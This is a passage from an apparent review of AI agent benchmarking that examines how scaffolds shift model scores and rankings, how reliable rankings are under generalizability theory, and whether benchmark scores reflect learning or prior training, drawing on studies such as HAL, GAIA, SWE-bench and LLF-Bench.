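Own-scaffold scores can't explain why a product leads. *When Agents Fail* includes GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex CLI and DeepSeek V4 Pro in DeepSeek's own scaffold as reference points, but it tests neither model in any other scaffold, so its results can't show how much the scaffold contributes to either model's score. Developers can also put very different amounts of effort into tuning, and Epoch AI warns that customising a scaffold for each model risks optimising it for the benchmark.

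Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept that the scaffold is part of any agent in real use but object when readers treat product scores as a ranking of models. Similarly, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends using several scaffolds to evaluate a model, but treats the scaffold as part of the system when the aim is to evaluate what people will use.

A company choosing between two finished coding agents should compare the products as sold. A company that wants a new model for its own scaffold should test the candidates in that scaffold. It doesn't matter if the scaffold favors some models over others, because the company will use the chosen model there. SWE-bench serves both groups with a leaderboard of complete systems and another on which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent.

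## How far the scaffold changes scores and rankings

### Gaps on public leaderboards

The largest scaffold effects come from public leaderboards. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), from a research group at Princeton University, covers nine benchmarks and tests many models in more than one scaffold. One benchmark, SWE-bench Verified Mini, is a set of 50 software issues. According to Zhang, Xu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of them on HAL in SWE-agent, a scaffold designed for such issues, but 34% in HAL's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort dropped from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's two scores were almost 48 points apart.

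Despite these large differences in scores, Claude led GPT-5 by 22 points in both scaffolds. A change of scaffold can halve a score without changing the ranking. Comparing models across scaffolds is a mistake, because it makes Claude, with 34% in the general scaffold, look worse than GPT-5, with 46% in SWE-agent.

On SWE-bench Pro, the six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5, at the top of that range, reached 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gain is about twice the gap between the first and sixth models. Adding a search assistant to an otherwise identical scaffold gained only about two points, but that was enough to put MiniMax 2.5 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6.

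These gaps are hard to interpret. The six models are close together partly because the comparison includes only the six best. Different teams built the scaffolds with different budgets, and nobody assigned models to scaffolds at random. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept that leaderboard data can't show which feature of a scaffold caused a difference.

### Five models in three scaffolds on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, a controlled study with hypotheses fixed in advance, tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each. The first scaffold, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and tool calls. In the second, the same model acts as a planner that divides up the task, an actor that carries out the parts and a rater that reviews the progress. In the third, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

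The headline result is that Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of GAIA's Level 2 questions correctly in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a gap of 28 points. These scores leave out attempts that crashed because of a fault in the provider's interface, which affected about a fifth of Opus's attempts in the two planning scaffolds. If the crashed attempts count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The 28-point gap is accurate only if those attempts would otherwise have succeeded as often as the rest. They may not have, because the fault came from a tool for fetching web pages, and questions that need it may be harder or easier than average.

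ReAct had an interactive browser, while the two planning scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. A difference between ReAct and either of the others could therefore come from the tools instead of how the scaffold organises the work. ReAct made 22.0 tool calls per attempt at the second level, compared with 8.8 and 6.4 for the planning scaffolds, but finding the same page may take more calls with a browser.

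Comparing the two planning scaffolds is safer because they had identical tools. At the second level, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.2% with the planner, actor and rater, and 86.0% with the plan written in advance. Writing the plan in advance was also the best scaffold for GPT-5.5, at 82.2%. At the first level, it was the worst for Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered only 22.6% of the questions correctly.

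The top-ranked model changes too. Gemini beats GPT-5.5 when the plan comes first, but the published differences imply that GPT-5.5 scored about 78% with the planner, actor and rater, ahead of Gemini. These leads of three or four points on 86 questions are too small to be sure of. A regression over all the attempts gives firmer evidence that scaffold effects differ between models (p < 0.0001), although it includes the ReAct runs, which used different tools.

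The study predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. With crashed attempts left out, this held for the Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but not on the harder ones, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. All the models ran with their reasoning modes switched off, so the study doesn't show whether a model that plans at length on its own would gain as much from a scaffold that makes it plan.

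### A small test and a scaffold that did all the work

The τ-bench experiment in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* is much smaller, with one attempt at each of 15 tasks. Switching between the benchmark's four built-in scaffolds changed a model's score by up to 26.7 points, or four tasks. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a scaffold where the model only chooses actions, but came last in one where the model also writes out its reasoning.

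The paper reports that chance variation in single attempts is about as large as these differences, and none of its significance tests found an effect. Scaffold choice accounted for 2.9% of the variance in results and model choice for 0.8%, and most of the rest came from the tasks. The paper takes this to suggest that the scaffold mattered more than the model, but that order is doubtful because both shares are so small and the data so noisy.

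The same paper gives a more convincing demonstration on ComtradeBench, its authors' own benchmark. The agent has to download trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit a clean set. In the original scaffold, ordinary code retried failed requests, removed the duplicates and made the submission. Seven models, from Llama-3.3-70B to Claude Fable 5, all submitted the same, entirely correct data on each of five seeds.

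The researchers then left these jobs to the models. Four still scored 1.0 against the correct records, GPT-4o averaged 0.4, and GPT-4o mini and Llama scored 0. Some of the low scores reflect trouble writing out and submitting a long list of records, which isn't quite the skill the benchmark is meant to test. But the example shows that a scaffold can hide every difference between seven very unequal models by doing the difficult part for them.

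### Three models crossed with three coding scaffolds

Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran three models in each of three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Between the minimal and full scaffolds from the date-checking example, they placed an "improved" one, which shortens the history, offers fewer tools and retries failed calls but has no self-checks or checkpoints. The scores are averages of two runs, in per cent:

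| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

Every model did better with each more elaborate scaffold. Going from the minimal scaffold to the full one added 13 points for GLM and 8.5 for each of the other models, while with the same scaffold, the best and worst models were at most 5 points apart. The average variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times the average variance across models.

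The scaffold has by far the largest effect on the score, with a variance of 16.7 squared percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the interaction between model and scaffold and 0.6 for the model. The ranking of the models depends only on the model and the interaction, and the interaction variance is three times the model variance. Each of the three models comes first in one of the scaffolds.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues count six ranking reversals out of nine possible comparisons. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, or one attempt out of 200. The others involve leads of 2 to 5 points, and whether those are real depends on how much scores vary between runs. Scaled from 500 tasks to 100, the spread that Bjarnason and colleagues measured would be about 3.4 points, enough to explain most of these leads. In this experiment, however, no combination's two runs differed by more than one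 point, which is surprisingly steady, but two runs are too few to rely on.

A 13-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance, so the effect on scores is well supported, but the ranking reversals need more runs to confirm. The ten-run experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues provides stronger evidence that the scaffold's effect depends on the model. Devstral-2 led DeepSWE-preview by 32 points in one scaffold and by half a point in the other.

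### Why more tasks cannot replace more scaffolds

If rankings depend on the scaffold, testers need to know how far to trust a ranking based on only one or two scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* studies this with generalizability theory, a branch of statistics that separates the differences a test is meant to measure from those caused by the testing conditions. It analyses 30,859 attempts from 22 benchmarks, nine from HAL and 13 from the Harbor Index collection. The reliability figures below cover the nine HAL benchmarks, with 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting a model at two reasoning settings as two models.

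Within each benchmark, the analysis treats the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), as a sum of effects:

log-odds = average + task + model + scaffold + (task × model) + (task × scaffold) + (model × scaffold)

Each effect has its own variance. If a tester runs every model on n_t tasks in n_s scaffolds, the reliability of the resulting model ranking is

reliability = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_TM/n_t + σ²_MS/n_s + σ²_e/(n_t · n_s))

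Here σ²_M is the variance between models, which the tester wants to measure. σ²_TM is large if models are good at different tasks, and σ²_MS is large if they do well in different scaffolds. σ²_e covers everything else, including chance, and equals π²/3, or about 3.3, on this scale. A reliability of 1 means the ranking would stay the same with other tasks and scaffolds of the same kind, and 0 means the ranking contains no information about the models. The formula leaves out the scaffold's own effect because a scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't change their order.

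Take an illustrative benchmark on which σ²_M, σ²_TM and σ²_MS are all 1:

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Attempts per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| unlimited | 1 | unlimited | 0.50 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 0.82 |

With one scaffold, running ten times as many tasks barely raises the reliability. The additional tasks shrink σ²_TM/n_t and the last term, which were already small, but σ²_MS/n_s stays at 1. If the scaffold happens to suit one model, that model keeps the same unfair advantage however many tasks are added. Spreading the original 100 attempts over five scaffolds raises the reliability to 0.78, but requires building or adapting five scaffolds.

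On the real benchmarks, the estimates are:

| Benchmark | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks | Ranking model-scaffold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |
| AssistantBench | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.935 |
| GAIA | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| USACO | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.994 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.993 |
| τ-bench airline | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
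| ScienceAgentBench | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.987 |
| SciCode | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.975 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |

The last column is high because, when the aim is to choose a complete agent, differences between scaffolds count as signal and only task selection and chance count as error. A leaderboard that is a poor guide to which model is better can therefore still be excellent for choosing an agent.

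Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097. That largest gain would be on τ-bench airline, while the gain on Online-Mind2Web would be close to zero.

The paper also estimates how well two scaffolds would agree about the models when both run the same tasks. Agreement ranges from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. This is almost the same as the range for ranking models because, with a single scaffold, the two formulas differ only in how they use σ²_TM/n_t, which is tiny on a benchmark with many tasks.

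The published reliabilities seem to describe rankings based on one scaffold, even though every benchmark in the data has two or three. For CORE-Bench Hard, putting the paper's average variance shares into the formula gives 0.83 with one scaffold, close to the published 0.841, and 0.93 with all three. The low published figures are therefore a fair warning about leaderboards that use a single scaffold, but averaging over the scaffolds already in the data should give more reliable rankings.

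All of these estimates are uncertain. The 95% interval for agreement between scaffolds on Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, has data for 13 models but only 14 combinations of model and scaffold, so just one model ran in both scaffolds. The estimates also depend on which models are compared. If the models are nearly equal in ability, σ²_M is small and the reliability will be low however good the benchmark is.

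The scores themselves are even less reliable, because a hard set of tasks or a weak scaffold changes a score even if it affects every model equally. HAL's results for Claude and GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, for example, show the same 22-point lead at two very different score levels.

Testers who care about general ability can also use more benchmarks. For the same number of tasks, the projected reliability rises from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with all nine. Running HAL's full set of tasks costs more than $47,000, but about 14 tasks from each benchmark would reach a reliability of roughly 0.71 for $8,144. This only helps with ranking models across many kinds of work, so a software company couldn't use it to find out which model is best at fixing its code.

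### One changed instruction in three environments

Most of these studies compare scaffolds that differ in many ways at once. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, changed a single instruction and measured the effect in three environments, using the EnvTraverse framework.

EnvTraverse connects agents to environments through a common interface, much like Gym's but without a reward. The environment first supplies a task description and any files the agent needs. The agent then submits actions in JSON, and after each one it receives a flag that shows whether the session has ended and a set of files, which can contain text, images or anything else. Because all environments use this interface, the same agent can run in each of them without changes to its code, prompts or tools.

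The agent was OpenAI's Codex with a small controller script. The baseline instruction was "Continue working until you have completed your task." The other version, which Rodionov calls Stop-and-report, asked the model to carry on while it was confident, but to stop and report any problem or uncertainty. Nobody read these reports, and the script only reminded the model of its goal, suggested rereading the description if necessary, and told it to continue.

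Rodionov tested both versions with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each at two levels of reasoning effort. ARC-AGI-3 consists of visual games whose rules the player has to work out. Agents score higher by completing more levels and by using fewer actions compared with people. On the 25 public games, Stop-and-report raised the average score in all four configurations, by 1.4 to 7.3 points. On AGI Maze, a set of labyrinths with keys, rivers and pits, it scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, with differences from −0.2 to +5.2 points. Rodionov had developed the instruction on ARC-AGI-3 without looking at AGI Maze, so the AGI Maze result is a fair test of whether the instruction works on other benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, the differences ranged from −1.5 to +2.3 points with no clear direction.

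Two other agents, made specifically for ARC-AGI-3, did better on its games. One, from Rodionov's earlier work, organises observations by level and attempt and requires the model to keep a written account of how the game works. It gives the model no additional rules or solutions, and the general agent could have done all of this itself. The other was Stop-and-report plus a script that restarts the game after a "game over". The environment's description already included the instruction to restart, so the script only automated a step the model knew to take.

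| Model and effort | Baseline | Stop-and-report | With scripted reset | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 34.9 | 45.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 | 52.4 | 61.4 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 | 77.3 | 84.6 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 97.9 |

The scripted reset recovered between 34% and 60% of the gap between Stop-and-report and the specialised agent. The model already had the rule about restarting, so the gain came from applying the rule rather than from new information.

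More information can lower an agent's score. In another experiment, the agent solved seven tutorial labyrinths with open maps before the scored one. The tutorials lowered GPT-5.5's score by up to 8.5 points, with both versions of the agent and at both effort levels. They raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by about two points at extra-high effort and had mixed effects at maximum effort.

The improvements came with higher costs, which Rodionov measured in tokens weighted roughly by price. Stop-and-report cost 2–52% more than the baseline on ARC-AGI-3 and about 7–40% more on AGI Maze. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the specialised agent cost nearly seven times as much as the baseline. The agents that scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 always cost more, so the gains may come from additional computation, better use of information, or both. Getting further in a game also raises the cost, because the agent plays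 more of it.

In at least one case, raising the reasoning effort would have been a better use of extra tokens than Stop-and-report. For GPT-5.5 at high effort, Stop-and-report increased usage from 9.4 to 14.2 million weighted tokens and the score from 27.6 to 34.9. Raising the reasoning effort with the baseline instruction increased usage to 16.1 million and the score to 50.5.

### Why studies disagree about models and scaffolds

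Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that, for long tasks and similar models, the scaffold often matters at least as much as the model. Exgentic, a comparison by Bandel and colleagues, suggests that the model matters more. It tested five agent designs with five models on six benchmarks, without adapting the agents to each benchmark. Rodionov reports that, in Exgentic's comparison of closed-source models, the model explained more of the variation in overall performance than the agent design did, although the design still made a difference for any given model.

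In Rodionov's results on ARC-AGI-3, the model and its reasoning effort also matter more than the scaffold. Changing the model or effort adds 45 to 62 points from the top to the bottom of each column in the table, while changing the scaffold adds at most 26 points within a row. The four configurations of model and effort rank in the same order under every scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* does not find that either models or scaffolds clearly matter more across HAL's nine benchmarks. Its estimates of the typical difference between models and between scaffolds are almost equal, and the scaffold estimate is very imprecise.

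These results are compatible, because whether the model or the scaffold seems to matter more depends on what the researchers chose to compare. Zhang, Xu and colleagues deliberately picked models within one point of each other on a coding leaderboard. If they had added a fourth model that scored 20 points below the average of the other three in every scaffold, the variance between models would have risen from 0.6 to about 75, while the variance between scaffolds would have stayed at 16.7. The model would then have seemed far more important, even with the same scaffolds and tasks.

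The choice of scaffolds matters in the same way. Without the minimal scaffold, which lacked retries and summaries, the variance between the remaining two would be 6.7 instead of 16.7. Exgentic used existing agents unmodified. Their developers had presumably already dealt with such basic problems, which would make the agents perform more alike.

The scaffold's effect also depends on the task. Rodionov's new instruction helped on ARC-AGI-3 but had no clear effect on Terminal-Bench, and ComtradeBench was an extreme case because ordinary code could handle all of its difficult parts. A scaffold can also help on some tasks and hurt on others, so its effects largely cancel out when averaged over six benchmarks. HAL's data offer some support for this. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates an 84% probability that success on individual tasks depends more on the match between scaffold and task than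 on the match between model and task.

A general claim that scaffolds matter more or less than models means little without the list of models, scaffolds and tasks behind it. A developer with a fixed model needs to know how much the score changes between scaffolds they might realistically use. Someone ranking models needs to know how much the effect of changing scaffolds varies from model to model, compared with the differences between the models' scores.

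## Whether the score measures learning or a model that arrives trained

A CartPole agent starts as a network with random weights and soon drops the pole. After enough episodes it can keep the pole up, and Brockman and colleagues built Gym to compare the algorithms that produce this improvement. The learning curve J(n) is an agent's expected reward per episode after n episodes of practice. Final performance is the level the curve eventually reaches, and sample complexity is the n at which it passes a threshold.

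In a typical test of a language agent, the model's weights stay fixed, the scaffold starts every episode with an empty memory, and the tester averages the results into a single score. That score is one point on a learning curve, but the tester usually doesn't know where on the curve it falls. The model may never have encountered the environment before, or its developer may have trained it there for thousands of episodes.

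An agent with fixed weights can still learn within an episode, because its context grows. ARC-AGI-3 rewards this directly by scoring agents partly on how few actions they need, which is close to measuring sample complexity within a single episode. Most agent benchmarks, however, give the same score to an agent that works out an unfamiliar website in five steps, one that needs 40, and one that already knew the site.

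### What pretraining supplies

Shunyu Yao, a co-creator of τ-bench, argues in the essay *The Second Half* (2025) that reinforcement learning has three components: the algorithm, the environment and the agent's prior knowledge. Researchers worked mostly on algorithms and started almost every experiment from scratch. With Gym, World of Bits and Universe, OpenAI turned to environments, hoping that good algorithms would master any software presented as an environment. It succeeded with the video game Dota and with robotic hands, but never came close to an agent that could use a computer or browse the web, and skills from one domain didn't transfer to another. Yao concludes that the missing component was prior knowledge, which language models obtained from pretraining on text, without reinforcement learning.

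Pretraining alone wasn't enough to play games well. In 2019, Yao trained an agent based on GPT-2 to play text adventures. It needed millions of steps to improve at one game, and the improvement didn't carry over to new games. People do far better at games they have never played, which Yao attributes to their ability to think as well as act. A player can reason that a dungeon is dangerous, that a weapon would help, and that a locked chest might contain one.

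Yao suggests that a pretrained model can benefit from thinking because it doesn't choose its thoughts at random. It has met similar reasoning in its training text and can use it to make a better choice. He admits that this is an intuition, not a full explanation. In classical theory, letting an agent think looks like a bad idea because it adds endless options that don't change the outside world. These options are like empty boxes. A random choice between two boxes, one of which contains $1 million, is worth $500,000 on average, but that value falls to nothing if someone adds infinitely many empty boxes.

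The choice of algorithm still matters a great deal when the starting model is the same, so Yao goes too far in suggesting that it may now be the most trivial component. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with several algorithms in GEM and found clear differences. GRPO, a popular algorithm, did reasonably well on single-turn problems but fell behind in games with many turns, because it gave every turn in an episode the same credit. PPO, which estimates the value of each situation, did very well at Sudoku and poorly at Minesweeper. But the choice of algorithm can't explain why a language agent can order a laptop on its first attempt while a network with random weights can't.

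How much prior knowledge should count towards a score depends on the kind of knowledge. Almost any user of a web agent will want it to know what a shopping basket is. An agent's familiarity with one company's software helps that company's customers, but a high score based on it is weak evidence of performance on other software. If the model has memorised the answer to a test question, its score on that question is no evidence of how well it would answer questions it hasn't memorised.

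A language model may have seen a benchmark's tasks or solutions during training. This is called contamination, and it is hard to rule out when the tasks are public. Players have published complete solutions to Zork, and the software issues in SWE-bench come from public repositories that also contain the human fixes. A model can benefit from this material even if its developer never intended to train on the benchmark. CartPole did not have this problem because its agents started from random weights, with no earlier training.

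### Practising and testing in the same environment

GEM's sample program can either train an agent or test one, depending on a single line of code. Its loop resets the environment, chooses actions and submits them, and the line that follows calls `agent.learn` with the latest action and reward. Without that line, the program only tests the agent.

Liu and colleagues used GEM both to train models and to test models that were already trained. For training, they reported average reward, sample efficiency and stability, much as Gym's designers would have wanted. For testing, they gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 20 database tasks and 57 command-line tasks, and reported success rates and the number of turns. GPT-5 had the highest success rate and took the fewest turns on both sets, but nobody outside the three companies knows how much each model had already been trained on similar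 tasks. Like GEM, OpenEnv was designed primarily for training, as Hugging Face's documentation shows, although evaluators can use the same `reset` and `step`.

A shared environment makes it easy to compare a model that has practised there with one that hasn't. In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) extended AgentGym with reinforcement learning and trained small Qwen2.5 models in five environments. On SciWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, training raised a model's score from 1.50 to 50.50. On TextCraft, a crafting game, their best 7-billion-parameter model scored 91%, up from 42% before training. These results measure learning in Gym's sense, because they compare the same model before and after a known course of practice.

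The same work also compares the trained models with commercial ones. On WebArena, the best trained model scored 26%, compared with 16% for GPT-4o and 28% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This shows that a small model can become competitive through practice in a particular environment, but not that it is about as capable as Gemini in general, since the researchers had trained it for this kind of task and Gemini had whatever training its developer had given it.

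How an agent's performance changes during training also matters, and a single test score doesn't show it. When Xi and colleagues allowed up to ten turns per episode on a search task, the agent improved quickly and then its performance collapsed. With five turns, it learned steadily but soon stopped improving. Starting with few turns and gradually allowing more produced the best final result.

A benchmark can show more than the effects of practice only if its tasks differ from the training tasks. How much they should differ depends on the claim being tested. Liu and colleagues trained a question-answering model on one dataset, HotpotQA, and tested it on seven. With a search tool, the trained model's average accuracy was 43.7%, against 10.2% for the original model without the tool. Accuracy also rose on the six datasets not used for training, so the model had learned more than the answers to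 its practice questions. But the published comparison doesn't include an untrained model with the search tool, so it can't separate the benefit of training from that of having the tool. Liu and colleagues also found that training on easy Sudoku puzzles improved results on some very different reasoning tasks. This is a more demanding test of transfer, but they describe the results only as encouraging first signs.

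*ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) separates training from testing more carefully. Its agents receive a working program and its documentation, but not its source code, and have to write a new program that behaves the same way. The researchers collected 30,459 candidate repositories from GitHub and excluded any that GitHub marks as forks or that an existing coding benchmark already used. They built 1,648 training environments from the rest and tested the trained model on a separate benchmark, ProgramBench.

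This removes the most direct route by which test programs could enter the training environments, though a repository can contain code copied from another without being a fork. It also doesn't affect what was in the pretraining data of the underlying model, Qwen3.8-27B. If that data included a test program's source code, withholding the code during the test wouldn't remove what the model had learned from it. The tasks were therefore held out from this round of training, but perhaps not from earlier ones.

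### Renaming the actions

Even on new tasks, an agent might score well because it recognises the interface. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* for a common training method, in which a model learns to imitate recorded trajectories from a stronger model. These trajectories often come from the environments that researchers later use for testing, so an agent could learn what each action does, or only which words usually come next.

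One study tested whether scores reflect learning or prior training by renaming the actions in 16 environments from AgentBench and AgentGym. One version used synonyms, such as `press` for `click`, and the other used meaningless symbols. The tasks, the observations and the effect of each action stayed the same, and the prompt still explained what every action did. An agent that relied on the explanations should have scored about as well as before.

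The most informative part of the experiment tested two Qwen3 and two Gemma 3 models before and after training on AgentGym's trajectories. The table shows the four models' average gain from training, calculated from the published scores. Each gain compares trained and untrained models tested with the same action names, so any extra difficulty from the new names affects both scores.

| Environment | Gain with original names | Gain with synonyms | Gain with symbols |
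|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 70.7 | 60.8 | 66.8 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 33.1 | 14.6 | 10.8 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 14.0 | −1.4 | −9.5 |

With synonyms in place of the original names, the models kept most of their improvement from training in WebShop, so they had clearly learned something about shopping. In SciWorld they lost more than half of it, and in ALFWorld training made them worse on average. Qwen3-8B, for instance, fell from 47 to 36.5 in ALFWorld with synonyms. A benchmark that used only the original names would have missed this drop, because with those names the model improved from 46 to 51.

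Judging by the logs, the likely reason is that trained agents had a habit of using the old command names. In ALFWorld, where `go to` had been replaced with `navigate to`, a trained agent kept writing `go to` even after the environment had repeatedly rejected it. In WebShop, one kept trying to `click` after it had been told that only `find` and `press` were valid. Untrained models, which had no such habit, almost never used the old names.

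Training could lower scores even when the names stayed the same. Qwen3-14B scored 100 on both the maze and Wordle tasks before training and 32 on both afterwards, apparently because imitating a fixed set of trajectories had replaced a better way of playing.

The drops appear larger in an older group of models, but they are harder to interpret. In AgentBench's version of WebShop, a Llama 2 model trained on AgentBench trajectories fell from 61.2 to 4.4 when synonyms replaced the action names, and to 3.1 when symbols did. Gu and colleagues compared these models with GPT models instead of untrained Llama 2 models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. One of the GPT models, GPT-5-mini, also fell from 36.2 to 1.25 with symbols, which shows that strange names can make an agent fail for reasons other than this training.

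A second experiment offered each action under both its old name and a synonym, and counted which one the agent used. The measure, called interface reliance, is

IR = exp( (1/K) Σₖ ln[(nₖ,old + 1) / (nₖ,new + 1)] )

K is the number of tasks, and nₖ,old and nₖ,new are how often the agent used each name in task k. Adding 1 avoids division by zero. An agent with no preference has an IR of about 1. One that uses the old name nine times and the new name once in every task has an IR of 5. To cancel any preference for the name listed first, the researchers ran everything twice, reversing the order the second time.

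On SciWorld, the four models had values from 0.22 to 0.88 before training and from 2.65 to 7.69 after it. In AgentBench's WebShop, however, two trained Llama 2 models had values of about 1, although the performance of models from the same family had collapsed there when only the new names were available. An agent may thus show no preference between two names and still fail without the familiar one, so the measure is a useful addition to the renaming test but can't replace it.

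Longer training sometimes narrowed the gap between scores with the original names and scores with new ones. On AgentBench's database tasks, Qwen3-8B's score with the original names rose early in training while its scores with new names fell, but the scores with new names later recovered. A developer who stopped at the first good score with the original names would have kept a model that handled new names worse. On SciWorld, the gap never closed.

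These agents learn both the task and the interface, in proportions that vary widely between environments. Other benchmarks could easily adopt the renaming test, because it needs no new tasks or checkers. It doesn't detect memorised answers, though, because an agent that knows which product to buy can buy it just as easily when `click` is renamed to `press`.

### Models that practised in one scaffold

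A model trained on agent tasks can come to depend on the scaffold used in training, just as it can on action names. *Orchard* (2026) tested coding models in OpenHands, mini-SWE-agent and Kimi-CLI. Scale-SWE produced invalid output in every scaffold except its own, so it had no measurable success rate elsewhere. OpenSWE-32B still worked outside its own scaffold but solved fewer issues. A comparison that used a single scaffold would give Scale-SWE a reasonable rank or put it last, depending on whether the tester chose the scaffold it was trained in.

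These models are partly learning how to write an edit. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) trained models on a different task, finding particular functions in a repository, and tested them on easy SWE-bench issues. Removing the file-editing commands from the training trajectories sharply lowered the success rate. The models needed to practise the form of an edit as well as finding the right place to make it.

Some developers deliberately make a model depend on its scaffold. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the company trains these coding models with reinforcement learning in the same scaffold that its customers use. It also adds 1.3 billion tokens of trajectories from other scaffolds to an earlier stage of training, so that the models can work in other scaffolds too. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes a method that also changes the scaffold's tools during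 training as the model improves. Removing these tools at the end lowers the score by up to 7.7 percentage points, so a test in a neutral scaffold would understate what the model and its scaffold can do together.

Training in one scaffold doesn't have to produce a model that works only there. *DCAS* (2026) found that a model trained on trajectories from one scaffold also improved in newer versions of it and in scaffolds it had never used. The trajectories contained explicit plans, and the proposed explanation is that planning is a skill that transfers. The experiments support this explanation only in part, because they lack a comparison with trajectories of the same length without plans.

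Yang and colleagues' results on ProgramBench can support either interpretation. They collected training trajectories in Claude Code, and training raised the share of tests passed in that scaffold by 7.97 points, from 34.87% to 42.84%. They also built Program-Agent, a more elaborate scaffold that separates exploration, writing and review. Training raised the share passed there by only 0.54 points, from 55.71% to 56.25%.

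Training may have added less in Program-Agent because that scaffold already forces every model to explore and revise. This seems more likely than the model having learned habits that help only in Claude Code, since Program-Agent runs on top of Claude Code and the basic tools were familiar. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much stronger model, also gained little from Program-Agent, moving from 57.68% to 58.97%, so the scaffold may have a ceiling not far above these scores. Whatever the reason, a researcher who tested only in Program-Agent would have concluded that the training hardly worked.

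### Tests that measure learning

To measure learning, a benchmark has to present something the agent can't already know and then record how quickly it improves. *LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023), whose name stands for learning from language feedback, has eight sets of problems designed with this aim, including movie recommendation, poetry, navigation and the control of a simulated robot arm. It uses Gym's `reset` and `step`, but the observation contains an instruction and written feedback on the last action. `step` still returns a numerical reward, which the tester records and the agent never receives.

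The simplest problem is a bandit, named after the slot machine. The agent repeatedly chooses one of several levers with unknown average payouts and tries to find the best. The usual measure of how fast it learns is regret, the reward it loses by not choosing the best lever from the start:

regret = Σₜ (μ* − μ(aₜ))

μ* is the best lever's average payout and μ(aₜ) is that of the lever chosen in round t. Suppose two levers pay 0.9 and 0.5 on average. An agent that pulls the worse one five times in 20 rounds has a regret of 5 × 0.4 = 2.0. Choosing at random would lead to a regret of 4.0 on average. Because `reset` shuffles the levers, no amount of pretraining can tell a model which one to pull first. In the navigation problem, `reset` can rearrange the connections between rooms for the same reason.

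Cheng and colleagues also tried to stop developers from tailoring an agent to the benchmark's wording. The environment supplies the instruction instead of leaving it to the agent's prompt. It can choose at random from about 4 to 20 paraphrases of each instruction and type of feedback, so an agent that works with only one phrasing will do badly.

LLF-Bench lets the tester choose what the feedback contains. It can report the result of an action, explain why a past action was good or bad, or suggest what to do or avoid next. In the household problems, the feedback comes from a known optimal solution, so an agent could succeed by following each suggestion without learning anything. To check for this, the tester could give suggestions in early episodes, withdraw them later and see whether the agent still succeeds. LLF-Bench also has a mode without feedback, intended for debugging, which would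 make a good control because if an agent does equally well without feedback, its score reflects what it already knew.

Poems illustrate how hard it is to exclude prior knowledge. Any current language model has already learned that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables. A custom syllable pattern is a better test, although the model has still learned beforehand how to write English verse. LLF-Bench depends on such general knowledge, because the agent has to understand the feedback before it can learn from it. Its randomisation hides the part of the task that the agent is supposed to learn.

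Most of this learning takes place within one problem, but an agent in regular use should also improve from one task to the next. In *The Second Half*, Yao argues that benchmarks miss this improvement because they usually run tasks independently and average the results. A software engineer at Google gets better at fixing issues as she becomes familiar with the company's code, but a coding agent under test starts each task with no memory of earlier work in the same repository. Brockman and colleagues had already planned, in the original Gym paper, to add sequences of increasingly difficult tasks for agents to solve in order, since the existing tasks were "meant to be solved from scratch".

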